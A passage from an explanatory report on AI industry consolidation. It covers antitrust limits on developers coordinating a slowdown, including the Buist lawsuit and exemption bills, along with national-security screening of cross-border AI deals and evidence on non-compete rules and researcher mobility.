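The companies could still lose under the rule of reason. Two leading developers would have a large share of the market, and their main justification would be safety, which the Supreme Court has rejected as a defence. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from them. As in a merger review, the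 companies would probably have a stronger case if they presented safety as part of a model's quality.

Hua and Belfield (2021) concluded in *AI & Antitrust* that a truly one-sided assist clause is lawful under EU law. But if competitors responded with matching public promises, the European Commission could treat the announcements as an understanding between the companies. Reaching that understanding would break the law even if nobody ever stopped training, and the companies could be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

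The EU exempts some joint research between competitors, but in existing markets their combined share must be at most 25%. In the six-firm market used earlier to explain the HHI, four of the 15 possible pairs would qualify, and none would include either of the two largest firms. Larger firms can seek an individual exemption, but they must prove the benefits and leave effective competition in place. Hua and Belfield describe this as a catch-22, because assistance is easier to justify when more competitors remain, but it then does less to slow the race. They suggest cooperating early and moving the assisting company's researchers to safety work instead of dismissing them.

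### The pacing proposal and the lawsuit

These questions were mostly theoretical for eight years, until Anthropic's research institute wrote in June 2026 that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, senior employees of several developers signed a statement in which they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a worldwide effort.

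On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow development of the most capable models so that safety work could keep up. He asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" the necessary talks and thought some of them would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

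Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. On 15 September its policy chief, Chris Lehane, revealed that OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He did not expect to need a waiver. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that he pointed to airlines, which can share sensitive information for safety purposes.

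Four subscribers to the companies' AI services sued on 18 September, six days after the essay. In Buist v. Anthropic, filed in federal court in California, they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. They want triple damages and a court order against the slowdown. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking the government for regulation. Joint lobbying is generally lawful even when the companies want a law that would reduce competition.

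The plaintiffs have no internal documents. They allege that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. That may not be enough, because the Supreme Court's decision in Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007) requires plaintiffs to give facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and four executives can like the same idea without committing to it. The weeks of private talks are more damaging to the companies, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing on a pace of development. The case would be much stronger if documents showed that the companies had discussed which training runs to delay and for how long.

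The plaintiffs also use Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk. This gives company lawyers a reason to advise executives not to raise the question in public. Levine (2026) noted in an October update to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the court had not yet certified a class, which would let the four plaintiffs represent other subscribers. No ruling in the case was known by early December.

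### The request for an exemption

AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is something that protects a company from competitors. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Attorney General Todd Blanche was less definite and said he would consult the rest of the administration first.

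In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks had introduced a narrower bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It concerns threats such as the theft of American models or their use as weapons. According to a one-page summary from Schiff's office, companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action and prove that they qualified for protection. Price-fixing and dividing up markets would remain illegal. Google supports the bill.

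In the House of Representatives, Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would also protect companies that coordinate delays to reduce AI security risks. That could cover a short pause after a theft or a dangerous test result. Neither proposal seems to cover a developer that gives up training because a rival is ahead.

Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. No exemption was known to have become law by early December.

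### The routes that already exist

Existing law already allows developers to cooperate in some ways. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems. According to its summary, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the lawyer Evan Miller, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. The table compares the main routes.

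| Route | Who has to act | Protection | Would it cover a promise to stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The companies, by notifying the authorities | Rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages | Generally not |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | The president and the attorney general | A defence against antitrust claims | Possibly |
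| Letter from the Justice Department or advisory opinion from the FTC | The agency | A statement of how the agency intends to act | Only as far as the agency is concerned |
| New exemption | Congress | Whatever Congress decides | If Congress includes it |
| Law requiring developers to pause | Congress | No agreement is necessary | Yes |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984, was written for joint research. Partners have 90 days after signing an agreement to notify the Justice Department and the FTC, but do not need their approval. OpenAI and Anthropic could use the act for a joint safety laboratory. But it generally does not protect a restriction on the partners' other research, unless the venture needs the restriction to prevent misuse of confidential information. The act could therefore cover a developer's assistance to a competitor but not its promise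 to stop competing. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, wants the authorities to presume that more AI collaborations are lawful.

The Defense Production Act could protect much more. It lets the president invite companies to make a voluntary agreement in the interest of national defence. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose, and officials supervise the work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. Congress designed the power mainly to increase supply, so using it for a pause in training would stretch its purpose. A pause would also need the support of the administration, which has so far been hostile.

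Guidance would be easier to obtain but offers less protection. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began a public inquiry about a replacement in February 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. Companies can also ask either agency about a specific plan. The agencies can respond quickly, as they promised during the pandemic to answer urgent health requests within seven days. However, a favourable answer does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like those in Buist.

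A law that ordered every developer to pause under defined conditions would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### Would an exemption make AI safer or protect the leaders?

The best argument for an exemption is that it could bring the safety benefits of a merger without the merger. In Gan's economic model of the race, a common rule for separate laboratories lowered the risk of catastrophe as much as having a single laboratory would. Felstead discusses a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test, and others pause work on similar models. No company wants to slow down alone, so to trust the scheme they need firm commitments, checks on one another and penalties for cheating. These create legal risk, because a plaintiff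 would use each of them to prove an agreement.

Legal uncertainty can also do harm without a court case. The International Center for Law & Economics points out that companies may narrow or abandon a useful project because their lawyers cannot predict how the authorities will see it. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a targeted exemption for this reason. Congress passed a similar one in 2015 for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

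Opponents think the leading developers would use an exemption to protect their position. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. In one precedent, Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Henkel began discussing how to make washing powder less harmful to the environment and ended up fixing prices. In 2011 the European Commission fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever a total of €315 million. Henkel escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel.

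A pause alone would not necessarily entrench anyone. If the four companies in the Buist suit paused for six months while Meta and the Chinese developers continued, the outsiders would catch up. The leaders would benefit if the rules also stopped the outsiders, because everyone would then keep their rank and the leaders could go on selling the best models. Ferguson's objection to combining regulation with an exemption is therefore stronger than a general suspicion of safety talks.

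The opponents of a broad exemption have the better case. The companies would decide what safety required, and customers would lose the right to sue if the companies abused the exemption. An exemption would be much harder to abuse if it covered only training above a set capability level, had an expiry date, required government observers and banned the companies from discussing prices or customers.

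The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of a group of unnamed experts, questioned in November, rejected a formal antitrust exemption from Congress but favoured guidance from the agencies. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and does not give exact numbers, so the result shows little more than which arguments are common. One expert preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

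### Whether the law favours a merger

For small developers, the law does favour merging over agreeing to slow down. In the six-firm example, D and F could merge without triggering the American presumption of illegality, so the authorities might well let them. If F instead promised D to stop training for six months, the agreement would be illegal per se, although it would do less lasting harm to competition.

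The leaders have less to gain from this difference. A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would probably trigger the presumption, and the merged company would still be in a race. Merging would stop the race only if nearly all the frontier developers joined, which no competition authority would be likely to accept. Cautious leaders therefore have more reason to slow down alone or lobby for a legal requirement than to merge.

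The incentive to merge is strongest when one developer has decided to give up its own attempt and help another, as the assist clause describes. Its lawyers would have good reason to recommend a closer combination than safety requires, with shared ownership, pooled staff and joint control, because a court would then be less likely to treat the promise to stop as a bare agreement. A merger also goes through a review with a deadline, and private challenges after clearance are uncommon, whereas customers could sue over a looser agreement for as long as it lasted. Even a developer that wanted to help only temporarily could find a permanent sale legally safer.

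## National-security screening of cross-border deals

A sale to a foreign buyer faces another obstacle. Governments review foreign investments and takeovers for security risks, separately from merger control, and can block a deal even if it would not harm competition. These reviews make a merger between an American and a Chinese developer nearly impossible, but hardly affect one between two American developers.

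### The American review

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of nine federal departments and offices chaired by the Treasury, can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. A 2018 law also lets it review smaller stakes in companies that work with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A frontier developer would very likely count as such a company, if only because its chatbot stores the private conversations of millions of Americans.

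According to FindLaw's copy of the regulation, a small stake comes under review only if it gives the investor access to non-public technical information, a director or observer on the board, or a say in important decisions beyond voting its shares. The eCFR, the official online edition of federal regulations, gives the example of a foreign company that owns 13% of an American business and appoints one of its seven directors. The foreign company does not control the business, but if the business were a frontier developer, the board seat alone would bring the stake under review.

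Most filings are voluntary, but the committee can also examine deals that nobody reported, including completed ones. A full review has three stages:

1. The committee has 45 days for a first review.
2. If it still has concerns, it can investigate for up to 45 more days.
3. If it refers the deal to the president, he has 15 days to decide.

In practice, a review can last much longer than these 105 days because companies often withdraw a filing and resubmit it to gain time. In 2025, gaps in government funding also paused the review period for a total of more than 120 days.

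The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) approved more than 90% of the deals it reviewed over five years, according to a government figure quoted by the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026). If the committee finds a risk, it usually negotiates conditions, as it did for about 12% of the full notices in 2025. These conditions can keep technical information from the foreign owner, place the owner's votes in a trust or add a government-approved director to the board. Companies abandoned seven deals that year because they rejected the conditions or the committee could find none that would work.

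Only the president can prohibit a deal. He prohibited two deals that companies notified in 2025. Both had already closed, according to Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026), so the buyers had to sell. In July 2025, for example, President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to give up Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video displays that it had bought about five years earlier.

The committee also considers whether a sensitive field has few suppliers other than the target company. Each merger between American developers would reduce the number of suppliers, and so make a foreign purchase of any remaining developer more sensitive.

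### Britain, the European Union and China

The table compares the four systems as they stood in December 2026. The EU column describes rules that member states must adopt by January 2028.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Foreign | British and foreign | From outside the EU | Foreign |
| Treatment of AI | Falls under critical technology or sensitive data | One of 17 sectors with compulsory notification | Compulsory approval for the most capable general-purpose models | Falls under key technologies and internet services |
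| Smaller stakes | If they bring information, a board seat or a say in decisions | Compulsory above 25%; the government can review others that bring influence | If they allow effective participation in management or control | If they bring material influence |
| Time limits | 45 + 45 days, then 15 for the president | 30 working days, then up to 75 more | 45 days, then no common limit | 15 + 30 + 60 working days, with extensions |
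| Who can prohibit | The president | A government minister | The member state concerned | An office led by the planning and commerce ministries |

The British system covers the most kinds of deal. It applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones and sets no minimum deal value, according to Mondaq's *UK National Security and Investment Act*. A deal that needs approval but closes without it has no legal effect. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026) sets out plans to narrow the AI category to companies that create or modify AI systems, which would still include every frontier developer with research staff in Britain. The current rules apply until new legislation takes effect, and Hill Dickinson's *Upcoming changes to the National Security and Investment Act* found no firm date for that.

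British ministers can also review a deal in which a buyer acquires technology but not the company that owns it. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese firm, Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. A foreign developer that hired a British start-up's team and licensed its software could therefore face a review even if it bought no shares.

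The European Union's revised regulation on screening foreign investment entered into force in July 2026. It will require approval before a foreign investor completes the purchase of a company that develops general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". The EU's AI Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. All 27 member states already screen foreign investment, but many do not yet require advance approval in all the sectors the regulation lists (Barth, Kemp and Coleman, 2026). The European Commission can recommend conditions or object, but the member state decides.

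Member states may not discriminate between countries outside the EU, so an American company would need approval to buy Mistral, just as a Chinese one would. A buyer from inside the EU would not need approval. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder in 2025, and the new regulation would not treat a stake like that as foreign. The approval requirement also excludes new businesses that foreign companies set up, so an American developer could open a laboratory in Paris and recruit Mistral's researchers without approval.

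No European government is known to have blocked the sale of a company that trains large general-purpose models. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, eight years before Britain's investment-screening law took effect. European governments have blocked deals in related industries, though. In November 2022, for example, Germany prohibited the sale of an Elmos chip factory to a Swedish company with a Chinese parent.

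China's rules date from 2021. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains that foreign investors must file before they take control of a company in a sensitive sector. An investor with less than half the shares can still have control if it can materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The authorities can prohibit a deal or order the two sides to undo it.

### American rules on investing in Chinese AI

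The United States also restricts what its own investors may buy abroad. Since 2 January 2025, federal rules have required them to report some investments in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies and have prohibited others. The AI prohibition covers companies developing systems for military use or mass surveillance, or any system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

A Chinese developer can be close to the frontier and still fall below that threshold. Researchers usually estimate training computation as six operations for each active parameter and each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

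6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a third of the threshold. An American investor in such a company would only have had to report the investment to the Treasury, unless the prohibition applied for another reason.

On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed rules that would close this gap. They would prohibit Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). The proposal, which implements a law Congress passed in December 2025, also covers Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) reports that it would apply only to investments above $50,000 and exempt many financial investments, including stock purchases. American funds could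 therefore presumably still buy Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares in Hong Kong, but an American developer could not take over either company.

The Treasury is accepting comments until 7 December 2026, and the existing rules remain in force until it replaces them. Rhodium Group says in *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) that the prohibitions are unusually broad for an administration otherwise relaxed about technology controls. It reads them as a sign that competition with China over technology limits what President Trump is willing to trade away.

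### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that can browse the web and write reports. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In May 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company. Manus then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff there and moved to Singapore, which let it avoid the American limits on investing in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

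Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion and began adding its technology to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, opened a security review the following month, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. On 27 April 2026 the agency prohibited the purchase and required the parties to withdraw. Its one-line statement did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

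The agency did not publish its reasons. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks it probably had four: Manus had developed advanced technology in China that may have needed an export licence, its data had links to China, its move to Singapore looked like an attempt to escape Chinese rules, and the sale would have strengthened an American competitor. Zhou is inferring these reasons, but they fit the outcome. If Zhou is right, the move to Singapore, which solved Manus's problem with American rules, probably worsened its problem with Chinese ones.

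Meta had paid for Manus and taken on its employees by the time of the decision (Quartz, 2026). By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus. In August, Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had created since the day of the purchase, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The founders were back in control by September. However, unwinding the deal cannot erase what Meta's engineers learned from Manus in the four months before the decision.

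Meta had a strong commercial reason to comply, because Chinese companies spend billions of dollars a year advertising on its platforms. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business in China, but Beijing would still have influence over a Chinese target's founders and staff. A developer that trained its models in China also could not easily move its data centres abroad.

Manus was not a frontier developer, since its agent relied on other companies' models. The Chinese authorities would presumably be even less willing to let an American company buy DeepSeek or Moonshot. They also seem to object to much smaller deals. Quartz cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese agencies told Moonshot and another model developer, StepFun, to refuse American investment unless it was cleared in advance, and that ByteDance faced similar limits.

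### Gulf and other state-linked investors

American developers have accepted large sums from investors linked to governments in the Gulf and Singapore. The table shows the main investments. Most of the contracts are private, so the last column is based partly on each company's voting arrangements.

| Developer | State-linked investors | Influence through votes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX of Abu Dhabi, from 2024 | Cannot appoint directors, because the OpenAI Foundation does |
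| Anthropic | A company linked to Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, from 2024; Qatar Investment Authority, from 2025; Singapore's GIC and MGX, in 2026 | The shares of the Mubadala-linked company came without votes; the founders and the trust control the main decisions |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | MGX and the Qatari and Omani state funds, from 2024; Saudi Arabia's Humain, with $3 billion in 2026 | Musk can outvote all other shareholders |

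The Mubadala-linked company bought its Anthropic shares from the estate of FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. Anthropic reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers for those shares on national-security grounds. In July 2025 Dario Amodei told staff in a leaked message that Anthropic would seek money from the Gulf after all. He wanted purely financial investments but acknowledged that investors could gain soft power simply because a developer hoped for more of their money later.

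A passive stake also makes an American review less likely. The committee generally can't review a small stake that gives a Gulf fund no technical information, board seat or say in decisions. Filing is compulsory for some investments by state-controlled funds, but mainly when the fund buys at least 25% of the votes, far more than any of these investors has.

The public cannot tell whether the committee reviewed any of these stakes, because the law requires it to keep even the existence of a filing confidential. But it often reviews Gulf investments. From 2023 to 2025 it received 61 notices, including repeat filings, involving investors from the United Arab Emirates, more than for any other country except China and Japan.

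The publicly known conditions mostly concern chips and ties to China. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment and give up its Chinese investments. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. A planned fast track for trusted investors in American companies would also make independence from foreign adversaries a central test, according to the Federal Register (2026). These conditions give Gulf investors a strong reason to stay close to the United States and reduce China's chance of using their money to build a competing group of developers.

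### One dominant developer per bloc

Together these rules divide the possible mergers by nationality.

| Merger | Main security reviews | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two American developers | Possibly British | Little obstacle |
| Two Chinese developers | None of the four, if neither has a significant foreign business | Little obstacle |
| An American and a Chinese developer | American and Chinese | Close to impossible |
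| An American buyer and a European developer | The target's national government | Harder, but possible |
| Two developers in the same EU country | None under the EU regulation | Little obstacle |

The British law could apply to a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic because both have staff in London and the law covers foreign targets that are active in Britain. Ministers could impose conditions on the London offices, but they would probably not try to stop a merger that the American government supported.

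Security screening would therefore allow all five American frontier developers to merge into one company and all six Chinese developers to merge into another, though competition authorities might object. A European developer could remain as a third if its government refused to let an American company buy it. Screening thus makes mergers much less likely to produce a single worldwide developer.

Two surviving developers might still be very unequal. If OpenAI merged with Anthropic, the six leading Chinese developers also merged, and no other developer had any revenue, the American company would have 90.5% of the market at current revenues and the Chinese one 9.5%. The HHI would be about 8,280 and the effective number of developers 1.2. Adding the revenue of Google, SpaceX and Meta to the American side would bring the effective number closer to one. The Chinese developer would be a stronger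 check on the American one than these figures suggest if its models were only a few months behind, but screening does not stop the American developer from extending its lead.

Ending the race with one developer per bloc could also be dangerous. In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, a two-team race with a 50% risk of disaster at an enmity of 1 has no risk at an enmity of 0.5. Security rules allow mergers between developers in the same country, who are probably the least hostile to each other, and leave an American and a Chinese developer as the last competitors.

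Governments can also reverse their decisions. President Biden blocked the purchase of U.S. Steel by Japan's Nippon Steel in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it five months later on conditions that included a special share for the government. The Trump administration has discussed a joint "Board of Investment" with China, although Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) stresses that the idea is undefined and has not changed the committee's powers. The limit on American-Chinese mergers will probably last as long as both governments regard AI as central to their rivalry, but it would not stop them from setting up a joint project themselves.

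### Support for national champions

A government that sees AI as a contest between countries may want its own developers to combine. The main evidence for this in the United States is that intelligence officials supported Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of Juniper as a way to compete with Huawei. For China, *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (China Money Network, 2026) mentions talks that could make Tencent the largest shareholder in Manus. Tencent had already invested in Manus before Meta bought it, so its interest may not reflect government policy.

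The US and Chinese governments have more often supported several companies at once. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In 2017 China's science ministry chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to lead different areas of AI, and it later added more companies. A government that depends on AI for defence has good reason to keep more than one supplier, because a single developer could charge what it liked or refuse some kinds of work. Neither government has shown much sign so far of wanting just one frontier developer.

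Screening can lead to domestic mergers that no government planned, because it removes foreign buyers and investors. If Moonshot ran short of money, American investors would face restrictions from both countries, and Alibaba, already a large shareholder, would be an obvious buyer. In the United States, a shortage of acceptable buyers could help two merging developers use the failing-firm defence, because a foreign company that could not get security clearance would be unlikely to count as an alternative buyer. American developers have many wealthy domestic investors, so a shortage of buyers is more likely to affect Chinese start-ups.

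## Studies of researcher mobility, non-compete rules and bidding for staff

A government that lets its developers merge cannot make their researchers stay. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and a merged developer could lose staff in the same way. If enough of them founded or strengthened competitors, their departures would partly undo the merger. This depends on how freely researchers can leave, where they go and whether a new company can still reach the frontier.

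### What happened when the law changed

A non-compete is a contract term that bars an employee from joining or founding a rival for a set time after leaving. Companies that use non-competes differ from other companies in many ways, so economists learn most about the effects of these terms from places where the law suddenly changed.

Michigan made non-competes enforceable by accident in March 1985, when a general antitrust reform repealed the 1905 statute that had made them void. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis did not mention non-competes, and a local lawyer recalled that the change came "out of the blue", so inventors had no reason to move in advance. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, used patents to follow 98,468 inventors from Michigan and ten other states that did not enforce non-competes. They counted a move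 when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer in the same state.

After the reform, Michigan inventors outside the car industry changed employers 19.8% less often, relative to inventors in the other states. The effect was larger for specialists. An inventor whose patents were one standard deviation more concentrated in a few technical fields changed employers a further 12.4% less often. Mobility in Michigan rose, but more slowly than elsewhere. California was one of the comparison states, so part of the gap may reflect the growth of Silicon Valley.

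Hawaii made the opposite change in July 2015, when it banned non-competes in new contracts for technology workers only. In *Locked In?*, Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues (2022) compared these workers with those in Hawaii's other industries and with technology workers in other states. Before the ban, about 9.1% of Hawaii's technology workers left their jobs each quarter. The ban raised that rate by about 11%, and new hires' pay by about 4%. From the second year the effects were weaker, at roughly 7% and 2%, and the data end in early 2017. The economists noted that the increase in mobility was similar in size to the decrease in Michigan, which they put at 15.4%, citing the published version of that study.

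Neither study counted new companies. An earlier one, by Toby Stuart and Olav Sorenson, is more relevant to mergers. As Marx and colleagues describe it, Stuart and Sorenson examined how many biotechnology companies people founded after others in the region were sold or went public. These events led to proportionally more new companies in states that did not enforce non-competes. A sale can therefore prompt people to leave and start competitors, especially where non-competes are not enforced.

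Non-competes can also push people out of their field. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) reports that after Michigan's reform, technical workers there became more likely to switch industries and earned less when they did. An AI researcher who spent a year outside the field would lose pay, and much of what they knew would be out of date.

These results apply only loosely to a few hundred frontier researchers. They are specialists, which suggests a larger effect than average, but they can afford lawyers, and a new employer may pay them while they wait out a non-compete. Most of those in the United States work in California, which already bars non-competes.

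The averages may also be the wrong measure, because they don't show where people would have gone. Suppose 300 researchers work at the frontier and 15% change employers each year. A 15.4% reduction would cut the number of moves from 45 to 38. Losing those seven moves would hardly matter if the researchers would have joined seven different large companies, but it could matter a great deal if they would have founded a company together, as Anthropic's seven co-founders did.

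### Non-compete law in 2026

California has refused to enforce non-competes since the nineteenth century, and since 2024 it has also barred employers from trying to enforce those signed in other states. This protects most staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, but the law has an exception for people who sell a business. A company that bought a whole developer could require the founders to promise not to compete as part of selling their shares, but it could not require this of people it merely hired. An acquisition can therefore do more than an acqui-hire to prevent founders from starting a competitor.

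In April 2024 the FTC adopted a rule banning nearly all non-competes nationwide, which it predicted would lead to more than 8,500 additional new businesses a year. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down that August, before it took effect, and the FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. The FTC now challenges individual employers' contracts, so the general rules still come from the states, which are moving in different directions. Washington, home to Microsoft and Amazon, passed a ban in 2026 that takes effect in June 2027. Since 2025, Florida has let employers hold some highly paid staff to non-competes of up to four years.

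British courts enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect the employer's legitimate interests. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, uses non-competes. According to TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing*, former employees said that many people working on Gemini faced six-month restrictions and senior researchers faced a year. Some spent that time on "garden leave", when they received full pay but couldn't work elsewhere. Google replied that it used non-competes selectively. When the leading developers are only months apart, a researcher's knowledge of unreleased models can lose most of its value during a year's leave.

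The British government proposed a three-month limit on non-competes in 2023 but never made it law. Its successor opened a consultation in November 2025 on options that included a time limit and a complete ban, and is not known to have changed the law since. China allows non-competes of up to two years if the employer pays compensation, so employees who leave may find it harder to start a competitor there than in California.

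### Other ways to keep people

The most threatening tool left to employers in California is a lawsuit over trade secrets, which the law protects even where non-competes are void. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, accused a former engineer of taking thousands of files before he founded a start-up that Uber bought. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI's staff to obtain secrets. A judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but let xAI amend it. Courts in some states can block an employee from taking a new job on the grounds that they would inevitably use a former employer's secrets. California's courts reject that argument, so a company there needs evidence that someone took or used its secrets.

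Unvested shares also discourage researchers from leaving. Employees usually receive shares over several years and lose the rest if they leave early. A researcher with $20 million of shares vesting evenly over four years gives up $10 million by leaving after two. Meta can replace that sum, but a new company can usually offer only its own shares, which may become worthless.

Notice periods and garden leave also favour large companies. A large company can wait six months for one recruit, but a start-up may run out of money or miss its chance to raise any if its founders cannot begin work. Most of these restraints therefore hinder researchers more in founding new developers than in moving between rich ones.

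Developers could also agree not to hire from one another. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe had such agreements until the Justice Department sued in 2010, and the four later paid $415 million to settle employees' claims. A merger achieves the same result legally, because two parts of one company do not need to bid against each other for staff.

### Developers founded by leavers

The table lists the best-known companies that people from leading AI laboratories founded to build general-purpose models or similarly ambitious systems. It leaves out obscure failures, so it overstates such companies' chances of success.

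| Company | Founded | Where founders came from | Reached the frontier? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 2019 | Google | No | Independent |
| Anthropic | 2021 | OpenAI | Yes | Independent |
| Character.AI | 2021 | Google | No | Founders went back to Google in 2024 |
| Adept | 2022 | Google, OpenAI | No | Chief executive and most staff went to Amazon |
| Inflection | 2022 | DeepMind | Nearly | Two of three founders and most staff went to Microsoft |
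| Mistral | 2023 | DeepMind, Meta | No | Independent |
| xAI | 2023 | Musk, with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and others | Yes | Part of SpaceX; has lost several founders |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | Mainly OpenAI | Unknown; no public model | Independent; one of three founders went to Meta |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | DeepMind | No | Held talks with Nvidia in October |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | Mainly OpenAI | No | Independent, but has lost several founders |
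| Ineffable Intelligence | 2026 | DeepMind | Too early | Independent |
| Discovery Loop | 2026 | Google | Too early | Independent |

Of the ten companies founded before 2026, Anthropic and xAI reached the frontier and Inflection came close. Three of the ten lost most of their leaders to a large technology company in a single deal, and at least three others, including xAI, lost individual founders. Anthropic and xAI are two of the five American frontier developers. A third, OpenAI, also began partly with people from other laboratories, including Ilya Sutskever from Google. Without these departures, the United States might have only Google and Meta at the frontier.

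However, both successes date from 2023 or earlier. Safe Superintelligence is now about two and a half years old and Thinking Machines nearly two. Both are older than xAI was when it caught up with the leading developers, but neither has shown a model that ranks with the leaders' models. Safe Superintelligence is a doubtful case, because it planned from the start to work without releasing products.

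Thinking Machines shows how quickly a new developer can lose key staff. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded it with several colleagues, and it raised $2 billion in its first year. Keenable's *The talent war runs one way* (2026) counts six researchers who had left by August 2026, four of them for OpenAI. One co-founder, Lilian Weng, resigned in July, saying she was exhausted. Two days later, reports emerged that she would lead OpenAI's research on recursive self-improvement, according to *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

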